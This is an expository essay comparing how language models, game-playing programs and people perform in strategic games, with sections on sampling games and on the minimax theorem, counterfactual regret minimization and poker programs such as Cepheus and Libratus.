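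The human data used for comparison in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) show how much such differences matter. Over 100 rounds with the same payoffs, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time when they kept one partner and 28.5 percent when their partners changed. A model that cooperates 40 percent of the time is therefore less cooperative than people who keep one partner but more cooperative than people whose partners change.

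Gao and Raffo gave this game to five small open models. None reproduced the large drop that people showed. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners supposedly changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. For people, keeping the same partner makes it worthwhile to build trust. Most of these models appear to cooperate by default, whether or not they will meet the partner again.

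Higher earnings alone don't show that the models played better than people. With a fixed partner, people averaged 212 points over the 100 rounds, and four of the five models earned more. Qwen earned 300, the most that two players can each get by cooperating. But its partner was another cooperative agent, so we can't tell from its score whether Qwen would have stopped cooperating with a partner who always defected.

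De Melo and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison by reusing the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. The scripted partners were either generous or exploitative, had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and showed different facial expressions. The older models responded to all three, as people do, but in very different proportions. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, the effect of the partner's strategy was 0.96 for Claude 3.5 and 0.18 for people, and the effect of reputation was 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for people. A model can therefore respond to the same things as people but much more rigidly, or give great weight to something that people nearly ignore.

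The protocol can also change what game theory predicts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of cases throughout a 15-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The models could message each other and were not told how many rounds there would be. Continued cooperation could therefore be an equilibrium, which a known last round would have ruled out. Comparing this result with Affonso's last-round figures does not show that one group of models was more trusting.

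Human turn-taking varies with the protocol too. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which two people had to pick different options, one of which paid more. Pairs took turns much more often when each player could see where the other was heading before committing than when both had to choose simultaneously. GPT-4 had to choose without seeing its partner's move, so people may have some of the same difficulty alternating under those conditions. Testing this would have required pairs of people playing under the same conditions as GPT-4.

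Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, collected their own human data, but from only ten people. They first entered language models in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 240 strategies, a collection that goes back to Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament. The models did about as well as the best strategies, and sometimes better. Singh and colleagues count wins as well as points, but winning matches is a poor goal in this game. Tit-for-tat can never finish a match with more points than its partner, yet it does well over a tournament because many partners end up cooperating with it.

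They then switched a partner's strategy in the middle of a match to see how quickly models and people adapted. They write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people, but they report the opposite in the abstract and results table, with the best model taking 3.7 rounds and people 5.4.

The table also has two figures that conflict if they cover the same rounds. It lists the model as averaging 4.25 points against an unchanging partner while cooperating 81.4 percent of the time, but under the study's payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37. The study therefore does not show whether people or models notice a change of partner sooner.

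### People playing with GPT-5.2

The best recent evidence comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma either with GPT-5.2 or with each other. Players earned 30 points each for mutual cooperation and 17 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 37 and the partner nothing. Each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and the GRIM strategy can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is at least 35 percent. Everyone played seven matches and knew whether the partner was an AI. Where the rules allowed chat, players could write anything.

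| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and further conversations added almost nothing. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90 percent of matches or more, with or without chat, so the change was on the human side. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64 percent of matches, and the person was nearly always the first to defect.

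People here could talk freely, unlike the participants in the S# experiments, but pairs of people still cooperated less than pairs of a person and GPT-5.2.

The comparison has some weaknesses. By the last three matches, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. People had 40 seconds to chat with each other but 120 seconds with GPT-5.2, to allow for its slower replies. Most of the matches with the AI also took place at a different university from the matches between people. The experiment had no matches between people without chat, so it can't show whether people trust a silent AI less than a silent person.

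People also used different strategies with human and AI partners, even when cooperation rates were similar. Anwar and Georgalos estimated what share of participants followed each of six strategies, assuming that each person followed one with occasional slips. When players could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, at about 40 percent, but it disappeared with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy with GPT-5.2, at about 40 percent, compared with 15 percent with a human partner.

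These estimates are less certain than they look, because a person who always cooperates and a person who plays tit-for-tat make the same moves until somebody defects. With GPT-5.2 and chat before every round, only 16 percent of rounds came after a defection. The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation just misses the usual threshold.

If the estimates are right, people had become less wary of defection. That did them little harm with GPT-5.2, which seldom defected first, but it would hurt them with a model that defects as soon as it safely can, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the last round of Affonso's games. A high cooperation rate with one model is therefore a poor predictor of how people would fare with another.

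Tit-for-tat was the strategy that best fit GPT-5.2's own moves. Without chat, it punished a defection for an average of 2.4 rounds, longer than people did, and often until the match ended. This resembles GPT-4's grudges, but long punishments don't prove a grudge, because tit-for-tat also keeps defecting as long as its partner does.

Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Judging by the paper's own counts, however, GPT-5.2 probably made most of those threats. The figure is based on 108 threats from matches with chat before every round, and people made only about 14 threats in those matches, so most of the empty threats must have come from GPT-5.2.

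The cooperation in this experiment also depended on people being able to interact directly with the AI. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied groups in which some members might consult an AI before deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. Those who could not use AI contributed less when they knew that others might. They had no chance to talk to the AI or learn from experience that it was a reliable partner.

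Even when a person and a model want the same thing, they may fail to agree on how to get it. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a game in which one player describes an abstract figure and the other has to pick it out of a set of ten, so they succeed or fail together. Partners swap roles over 50 rounds, and the same figures recur, so a pair can develop its own names for them.

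Pairs of people picked the right figure 81 percent of the time at first and 93 percent by the end. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56 to 99 percent, but pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 improved only from 54 to about 70 percent. People mostly used short comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe the shapes at length. Mutual cooperation is an obvious arrangement for both players to aim at in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this game had many possible arrangements, and people and GPT-5 were inclined toward different ones. Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons as people do. Its messages became as brief as people's, and the mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but remained well behind pairs of people.

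## What a handful of games can establish

A program that earns as much as people in four games may still be worse than people at social reasoning. The four games may be unlike most others, or the experiment may be too small to detect a real difference. Two players can also earn the same amount in different ways, and the people in the experiment may have played better or worse than people usually do.

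### Games are a sample too

Experimenters test many people because people differ, so a result from three of them might not hold for anyone else. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that the same is true of the materials in an experiment. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain his argument with an example. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher tests a large group on a random sample of each and finds that people do better on the nouns. Another researcher draws different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be statistically significant and can hold up with new participants who get the same words. Yet neither is true of nouns and verbs in general, because the first researcher happened to draw easier nouns and the second easier verbs.

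Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researchers treat their words as fixed when they could have drawn many others. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for chance differences among participants but not among words found nonexistent effects at least ten times as often as they should have. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that the problem also arises with other materials, such as photographs of people, and offered a statistical method that treats both participants and materials as samples.

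When researchers test a language model, the wording of the question is also a sample, one of many they could have used. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, and it was right 48 percent of the time. It was right 76 percent of the time when they reworded the question slightly, and 30 percent when they kept the original wording but asked it to count "airedale" instead. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error is about 4 points, but that margin covers only chance differences between lists. GPT-4 is an old model and counting is not a game, but if a researcher describes a game to a model in only one way, the result could also change with a different description, and the margin of error would not reflect that.

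In a comparison of people and machines, the materials are the games. Suppose, to take an invented example, that an AI earns as much as people on average across some large class of games, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. In some games it earns more than people and in others less, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across games. A researcher draws n games at random and records m matches per game for the AI and m for people. The estimated average difference then has a variance of

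(τ² + v/m) / n

where τ is the standard deviation across games and v is the variance due to chance differences between matches of the same game. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, derive a formula of this form for a similar comparison. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 on each side, v is 2 × 0.20², or 0.08. These are the resulting 95 percent intervals:

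| Games | Matches per game on each side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | ±0.21 |
| 4 | Unlimited | ±0.16 |
| 40 | 1 | ±0.10 |
| 38 | Unlimited | ±0.03 |

Adding participants reduces only the v/m term, so with four games the interval cannot shrink below ±0.16. That is wide, given that mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the 2014 study's Prisoner's Dilemma differ by 0.40. Forty matches on each side, spread over 40 games, would give a more precise answer than an unlimited number of matches in four games.

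The standard deviation of 0.10 is invented, and four games are too few to estimate the real one well. If four randomly drawn games had a standard deviation of 0.10, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.37.

These calculations also assume that the researcher drew the games at random from a defined class, which researchers rarely do. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used three well-known games and one of their own. Affonso chose 38 games to represent the standard ones in experimental economics, but only 28 remain if we count each set of variants once. The 38 include, for example, four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three of one public goods game. Standard games are also not typical, which is a bigger problem. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, became famous because it poses an unusually sharp problem. A player's average over famous games could therefore be higher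 or lower than its average over all games, and no formula gives the size of the error.

### A tie is not evidence of equality

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded from average payoffs and standard errors that S++ and people did about the same with human partners. Those figures are consistent with equality, but they may also be consistent with a sizable difference. The same is true whenever a significance test finds no difference. Such a test measures how surprising the results would be if the two players were equal, and results from a small or noisy experiment are seldom surprising. If a nonsignificant result counted as proof of equality, a worse experiment would make it easier to show that an AI matches people.

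To show equality, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.05. The test then has to rule out both that the AI earns at least 0.05 less than people and that it earns at least 0.05 more. By the usual standard, it does so if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

Four games are not enough for this. With the standard deviation of 0.10 from the example and unlimited participants, the 90 percent interval would be about ±0.12, so the AI would fail the test even if the measured difference were exactly zero. It could pass with 13 games, but only if the measured difference were almost zero. An AI that truly equals people would need about 36 games to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

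Even a precise average can hide large differences. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which students chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. On average, students chose Black partners about equally often in either pose (23 and 22 percent of the time), but pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners. Students chose one man 47 percent of the time in a constricted pose and 13 percent in an expansive one. Similarly, an AI that earns 0.30 more than people in one game and 0.30 less in another ties with them on average but does not match them in either game, so the results for each game are more informative than the average alone.

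### Equal earnings from different strategies

Strategies that earn the same amount in a game can also earn very different amounts under other conditions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the 2014 study, two players who both always cooperate, both play tit-for-tat, or both play GRIM will cooperate in every round and earn 0.60 each. If one player defects once by mistake, two unconditional cooperators go straight back to 0.60. Two tit-for-tat players start taking turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move, and average 0.50. Two GRIM players end up defecting forever and earn 0.20. An experiment without mistakes cannot distinguish these pairs.

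Manning and Horton give an example of a perfect match with human behavior that did not carry over to other games. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The best choice therefore depends on what the other player will do, and on what that player expects. Manning and Horton told each AI agent to always pick a particular number, and chose the mix of agents to match the distribution of people's choices exactly. When the rules changed, people changed their choices but the agents did not. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, the instructions no longer made sense because the agents had been told to pick numbers that weren't available.

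Manning and Horton told some agents to reason a given number of steps about the other player. These agents matched people's choices in the original game less closely than other agents did, but predicted people's choices in the new versions much better.

A language model can also do well in a famous game by recalling what it has read about the game. The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, often with advice on how to play. To make the game harder to recognize, Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and varied the letters and their order. But his basic version kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Crandall and colleagues describe as traditional, so a model could still recognize the game from the numbers alone.

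If a model relied on recall to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, its earnings would be a poor guide to games that nobody has written about. Researchers could test for this by giving models both famous games and newly generated ones that pose the same problem with unfamiliar payoffs and rules. A model that did much worse in the new games would probably have relied on recall in the famous ones. People should play both kinds too, because the new games may be harder and some participants will also know the famous ones. The graduate students and researchers in the 2014 experiment may well have heard of the Prisoner's Dilemma. S++ does not raise this concern, because it computes its strategies from the payoffs.

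### People play differently from one setting to the next

Human play also varies between groups. Manning and Horton had new participants play a version of the 11–20 game with numbers from 1 to 10. The strategic problem was the same, but the most common choice was 8, compared with the equivalent of 7 in the original experiment, so an AI that matched one group would not have matched the other. Results can also change as players gain experience. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, the gap in cooperation between human pairs and mixed pairs had narrowed by the last three matches.

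*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much the setting matters. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by keeping their own money. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether letting members pay to punish one another helps.

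Most studies of this question vary one or two features of the game and hold the rest constant. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers on the 2025 study, and his colleagues have proposed "integrative experiments," in which researchers list the features that might matter, treat every combination as a possible experiment, and sample from the combinations. Alsobay and colleagues listed 14 features, including group size (from 2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (from 1 to 30), and whether players could chat. They ran 160 pairs of games spread evenly over the possible combinations. The two games in each pair were identical except that only one allowed punishment. To check their findings, they then drew 20 new pairs at random and ran each game 8 to 12 times. In all, 7,100 people took part.

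Punishment raised contributions on average, from 73 to 80 percent of players' money in the first set of games. But it costs both the punisher and the punished player money. In the 20 new settings, its effect on the study's measure of group earnings ranged from a 44 percent reduction to a 29 percent increase. Chance exaggerates this range, because only about a third of the variation in measured effects came from real differences between settings. Still, researchers who had studied only one of these settings could have concluded that punishment helps groups or that it harms them.

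Some features that mattered look cosmetic. In some games, players' money started in their own accounts and they chose how much to contribute. In others, it started in the common fund and they chose how much to withdraw, which is financially equivalent. Starting with the money in the fund made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, but less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing.

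Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict how much groups would earn with punishment in the 20 new settings. The academics' average predictions and the laypeople's were both hardly better than guessing the overall average for every setting. A statistical model fitted to the first set of games explained about half of the variation and predicted better than any of the 553 people. With only 20 settings, the model's lead over the academics' average prediction is not quite statistically significant. But the academics' poor results are a reason to doubt that researchers can judge which games are representative.

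People's reasoning varies between games as well. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games. Each person played 20 games, once each, with a new partner every time and no feedback. The researchers scored theories of human play on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a neural network trained on the choices gets 100. Nash equilibrium scored 24. A model in which people think one step ahead, make errors and avoid risk scored 82. Letting the depth of reasoning and the error rate vary with the game raised the score to 97.

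Human strategic skill therefore varies from game to game, so there is no single human level for an AI to match. People respond well in some games and erratically in others, and they take longer and feel less sure of their choices in games that Zhu and colleagues classify as complex. Tying with people is less impressive in a game they find confusing than in one they play well.

### Drawing games from a defined class

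David Robinson and David Goforth classified two-by-two games into 144 types by how the players rank the outcomes, which gives researchers a list to draw from at random. Zhu and colleagues generated games from every type in which at least one combination of moves is an equilibrium. This leaves out games like matching pennies, where both players have to randomize.

Zhu and colleagues also had to decide how heavily to weight each type. By their count, in 87.5 percent of the types at least one player has an action that is better whatever the other player does, so they generated three games for each type where both players have such an action, eight where only one does, and 22 where neither does. An AI's average over "all two-by-two games" would depend on these weights. If every type counted equally, the average would mostly reflect games in which one or both players have an obvious move, at least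 when they meet only once.

Manning and Horton defined a much larger class by varying the 11–20 game. In each version, two players pick whole numbers from a range, earn points for their own number, and may earn a bonus that depends on both. In one example, they pick numbers from 5 to 14, and both get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly six. Some bonuses can go to both players and others only to one. They combined ranges, bonus sizes and rules to produce 883,320 games, nearly all surely absent from any model's training data. They then drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each, about three per game. Spreading the budget over many games is sensible because precision depends mainly on the number of games.

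They used these games to test how well GPT-4o agents given instructions about strategic reasoning could predict people's choices. On average, the agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o did without such instructions. The ratio was 1.38 compared with Nash equilibrium and 1.48 compared with a leading theory of how people reason about one another, but only 1.22 compared with guessing every number equally often. Guessing this way therefore predicted people better than either theory did, which makes the agents' advantage over the theories less impressive.

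Manning and Horton drew the games at random, so their results extend, within a known margin of error, to all 883,320 games, including those nobody has played. The results do not extend to repeated games, because each person made only one choice. They also concern how well an AI predicts people, not how much it earns when playing with them.

The same design would work for comparing people and machines in repeated games. Researchers could vary the payoffs, the chance of another round, the wording, and whether players can chat, then draw 150 combinations at random. For each combination, they would record a match between two people and a match between a person and the AI. With the invented figures used earlier, the 95 percent interval for the average difference would be about ±0.05. The experiment would take 300 matches, and 450 people if nobody played twice. Crandall and colleagues ran more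 matches in their S# experiments, though with about half as many people, so an experiment of this size looks feasible.

### When a few games are enough

Some psychologists deny that general conclusions require large samples of materials. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, summarizes his argument that psychologists routinely make sweeping claims that their statistics do not support. *Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on that argument, replies that generalizing requires a theory of what different situations have in common, which observing an effect in many situations does not supply. Simonsohn thinks five to ten sets of materials can be more than enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations for the effect.

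This is a good reply when the claim is about what causes something or whether it is possible. A single game can disprove the claim that no program can cooperate with people as often as people cooperate with each other. The finding that messages increased cooperation between people and S# is also fairly convincing with only three games, because the games were quite different and cooperation increased in all of them.

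But Simonsohn's argument is about showing that an effect has the cause researchers think it has. The claim that an AI equals people across a class of games is about the size of a difference, and a few games can support it only if that difference is about the same throughout the class. To show that it is, we would need either a theory that explains why it should be or measurements from several games in the class.

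Crandall and colleagues partly addressed this by choosing games from different classes. With only one game per class, though, they could not see how much results vary within a class. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that failing to sample materials also makes it harder to know what an experiment has measured. If S# does well in Chicken, the reason might be something all games of that class share or something peculiar to Chicken. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis propose dividing the possible materials into groups and drawing from each by a procedure others can repeat. Doing this with games would keep the variety Crandall and colleagues wanted, and drawing several games from each class would show whether the classes are as uniform as their argument requires.

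## Why equilibrium play is enough in two-player poker

To learn how well an AI plays a class of games, researchers usually have to test it on a sample of them, unless they can prove something about the whole class. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, from rock-paper-scissors to heads-up poker, has a strategy that protects a player against every opponent. The programs that beat poker professionals approximated that strategy, so they did not have to model the people they were playing.

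### The minimax theorem

Suppose one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the same amounts with the sign reversed:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If the row player always picks the top row, a column player who notices will pick the right column and win 1 every round. Always picking the bottom row fails in the same way against the left column. The row player does better by randomizing. Picking the top row with probability p earns, on average,

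2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against the left column, and

−p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the right column.

Raising p, the probability of picking the top row, increases the row player's average payoff against one column and lowers it against the other, so the worst case is best where the two averages are equal. At p = 0.4 both are 0.2, so the row player averages 0.2 a round whatever the column player does. By the same calculation, a column player who picks left 40 percent of the time loses an average of 0.2 against either row. The row player can therefore guarantee an average of 0.2, and the column player can keep the row player from averaging more.

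Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this result:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may involve randomizing, and u is the row player's average payoff. The left side is the row player's maximin payoff. The right side is the lowest payoff the column player can hold the row player to. In the example, the two sides would be −1 and 1 if nobody could randomize, but with randomizing both are 0.2. This shared payoff, v, is the value of the game.

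The theorem makes a Nash equilibrium much more useful here than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium. The row player cannot gain by switching strategies, so no strategy earns more than u(x\*, y\*) against y\*. The column player cannot gain by switching either, and any gain of theirs would be the row player's loss, so no strategy holds x\* below u(x\*, y\*). The row player can thus guarantee u(x\*, y\*) and the column player can prevent more, so u(x\*, y\*) equals v. Every equilibrium therefore gives the players the same payoffs, and each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees them at least that payoff against any opponent.

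Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, *Student of Games*, 2021). If the row player follows one equilibrium and the column player follows another, the row player gets at least v, because their own strategy guarantees it, and at most v, because the column player's strategy prevents more. Neither can gain by switching, so this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. A player therefore never has to find out which equilibrium the opponent is following. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, if one player follows the football equilibrium and the other follows the ballet equilibrium, both get nothing.

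In two-player poker, one seat has an advantage, so the game's value for the other is negative. But players alternate seats, and the expected loss in one equals the expected gain in the other. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both can therefore expect at least to break even. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, call this property "unbeatability" and note that it does not hold with a third player or when payoffs do not sum to zero.

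A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff against its worst-case opponent falls below the equilibrium payoff. A row player who picks the top row half the time averages 0 against an opponent who always picks the right column, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.2. Always picking the top row has an exploitability of 1.2. Researchers can therefore grade a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game without choosing test opponents, if the game is small enough to compute the worst case.

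### One value, but often many equilibria

The theorem gives a game a single equilibrium value, but the game can have many equilibrium strategies. Kuhn poker, a toy version with three cards, is an example. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and then a player may bet one more chip in a single round of betting. In equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time, as long as they adjust how often they bet with the highest card and call a bet with the middle one. All of these strategies lose an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand against a perfect opponent.

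The choice between equilibria can still matter when the opponent makes mistakes. For example, the opponent may make a bet that no equilibrium player would make. Many replies are compatible with equilibrium because they only have to make the bet unprofitable, but some of them win more against it than others. Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, studied a simplified no-limit poker game and found that the usual criteria for choosing among equilibria still left infinitely many. He proposed a criterion that leaves only one, by assuming that the opponent is playing as rationally as the observed moves allow. A player who chooses another equilibrium may win less but keeps the same guarantee.

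### Repetition gives the players nothing to bargain over

If the players repeat the game in the table above, their average payoffs still add up to zero and could be anything from (2, −2) to (−1, 1). In an equilibrium of the repeated game, however, the row player must get at least 0.2 a round, because otherwise they would switch to picking the top row 40 percent of the time in every round. For the same reason, the column player must get at least −0.2. If the row player got more than 0.2, the column player would get less than −0.2, so the only possible equilibrium payoffs are (0.2, −0.2).

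This argument holds however long the match lasts and however patient the players are. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee only 0.20 a round but both can get 0.60, and by the folk theorem, patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs above the minimum. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no arrangement, such as going easy on an opponent now in return for a later favor, can leave both players better off than their guarantees.

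A poker match in which both players' chips reset before every hand works the same way. A strategy that at least breaks even over a pair of hands, one in each seat, also does so over ten thousand hands, even if it ignores what happened earlier. If the chips carry over, the hands affect one another, but the whole match is one larger zero-sum game with its own value.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

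Two short equations solve the game in the table. Johanson counted 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points in heads-up limit hold'em, too many for a similar solution. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) worked instead. A program using CFR plays against itself and adjusts its strategy after each round according to its regret, meaning how much more it would have earned with another action.

The small game shows how the adjustment works. In round 1, both players choose at random. The top row earns the row player an average of 0.5 against this opponent and the bottom row earns 0, so choosing at random earns 0.25. The row player's regret is therefore 0.25 for the top row and −0.25 for the bottom row. A rule called regret matching then sets the next strategy. It ignores actions with negative total regret and plays the others in proportion to their totals:

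probability of action a in the next round = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all actions)

where R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a so far, or zero if the total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

In round 2, the row player therefore picks the top row with probability 1. The same calculation leads the column player to pick right with probability 1, so the row player loses 1 but would have won 1 with the bottom row. This raises the regret for the bottom row by 2, to 1.75, while the regret for the top row stays at 0.25. In round 3, the row player picks the top row with probability 0.25/2.00, or 12.5 percent.

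The strategies can keep swinging back and forth like this, but each player's average strategy over all rounds approaches equilibrium. To see why, suppose that after many rounds neither player has an average regret above some small amount ε. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies and ū the row player's average payoff. The row player's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have earned more than ū + ε against the column player's moves:

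max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε

The column player's low regret means that no fixed strategy would have held the row player below ū − ε:

min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε

Subtracting one from the other gives

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε

The value of the game lies between the two quantities on the left, so each average strategy is exploitable by at most 2ε. The players' actual earnings, ū, cancel because one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so the argument depends on the game being zero-sum.

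Poker is more complicated because a player makes several decisions in a hand without seeing the opponent's cards. CFR keeps a separate table of regrets for every combination of the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. At each of these decision points, the program calculates what each action would have earned if the player had done everything possible to get there, weighted by how likely the deal and the opponent's play were to lead there. The method is called "counterfactual" because of this hypothetical. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues, who introduced it in 2007, proved that a player's regret for the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at all these points. A program can therefore improve its strategy for the whole game one decision at a time.

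Schmid and colleagues report that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. To be sure of halving the error, a program has to play four times as many rounds. A later version, CFR+, usually converges much faster because it never lets a running total fall below zero. In the example, the column player's regret for the left column is −3.25 after two rounds. Under the original rule, regret will not lead the column player to choose left until later rounds have made up that deficit. Under CFR+, the total is zero, so the column player can return to left as soon as left would have done better.

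### Making the method work at full size

No-limit hold'em has far too many decision points for a program to keep a table for each. The standard solution, as Ganzfried describes it, is to build a smaller game that resembles the real one, solve it with CFR, and use the result to play the real game. The smaller game, called an abstraction, treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes.

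If the opponent bets an amount that the abstraction does not include, the program has to act as if the bet were some other size. The team behind the poker program DeepStack tested how much this matters with a search for weaknesses that puts a lower limit on a program's exploitability. The search beat several leading abstraction-based programs by more than 300 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per 100 hands, while a player who folds every hand loses 75.

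The remedy was to solve the situation the players had reached, in finer detail, during the hand. Chess programs have always done something like this, but it is harder in poker because the best move depends on parts of the game the players did not reach. Suppose one player makes a large bet at the end of a hand. Whether the other should call depends on how often the bettor would make that bet with a weak hand, and therefore on which weak hands the bettor would have folded earlier. If a program calculates its reply by assuming that its opponent has a particular mix of hands at that point, an opponent with a different mix may be able to exploit it.

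Schmid and colleagues explain how safe re-solving lets a program compute a new strategy partway through a hand without becoming more exploitable, even if its assumptions about the opponent's hand are wrong. The program keeps two things from its earlier solution: how likely it would have been to reach this point with each hand it could hold, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each of theirs. It then looks for a new strategy that doesn't let the opponent earn more than those amounts. DeepStack did this at every decision and used a neural network to estimate what would happen beyond the next few moves.

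### From Polaris to Libratus

Four results between 2008 and 2017 made the case that programs could play heads-up poker as well as people or better:

| Program | Game | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | Limit | Six sessions against professionals, each of 500 deals played twice | Three won, two lost, one tied |
| Cepheus (2015) | Limit | Exploitability computed directly | Less than 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands |
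| DeepStack (2017) | No-limit | 44,852 hands against 33 professionals | Won by about 49 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Libratus (2017) | No-limit | 120,000 hands against four heads-up specialists | Won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |

Polaris, from the University of Alberta, was the first program to win a serious match against professionals. In each session, two professionals played Polaris with the same deals but from opposite seats, so neither side could win just by getting better cards. Polaris won three sessions, lost two and tied one. This narrow result is stronger evidence that it could compete with professionals than that it was better than them.

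Cepheus, from the same university, made matches unnecessary in the limit game. Michael Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ for the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core, then computed how much a perfect opponent could win from the resulting strategy. It was so little that someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not be statistically confident of being ahead. Bowling's team therefore called the game "essentially" solved. They also found that the game's value to the dealer is between 8.8 and 9.0 big blinds per 100 hands. No result in a general-sum game is comparable, because Cepheus's guarantee covers every possible opponent.

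DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin, but only 11 of its 33 opponents finished the 3,000 hands that the researchers had asked for. Only the top three could win a prize, which gave the others little reason to concentrate. DeepStack finished ahead of all 11, and its lead was statistically significant against 10 of them. A margin of 49 big blinds per 100 hands is enormous, and probably reflects these players' mistakes as much as DeepStack's skill.

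Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, faced a much harder test. Over 20 days it played four of the best heads-up players in the world, who split $200,000 according to how well they did and compared notes in the evenings on how to beat it. Libratus won by far more than chance could explain. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that it needed more than 15 million core-hours of computing.

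Neither no-limit program has as strong a guarantee as Cepheus. The full no-limit game is too large for anyone to compute a strategy's exploitability, so the evidence for these programs consists of the matches, the search for weaknesses, and the theory behind the method.

The same approach has since worked in other games. Schmid and colleagues built one algorithm, Student of Games, that learns by self-play and combines search with a form of CFR. It reached a high level in chess and Go, and it beat the strongest openly available heads-up poker program. It also beat the best previous program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which one player's detectives hunt the other's hidden fugitive. Results in one large game are therefore good evidence about another when both are two-player and zero-sum. Schmid and colleagues limited their work to such games because Nash equilibria offer weaker guarantees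 outside them.
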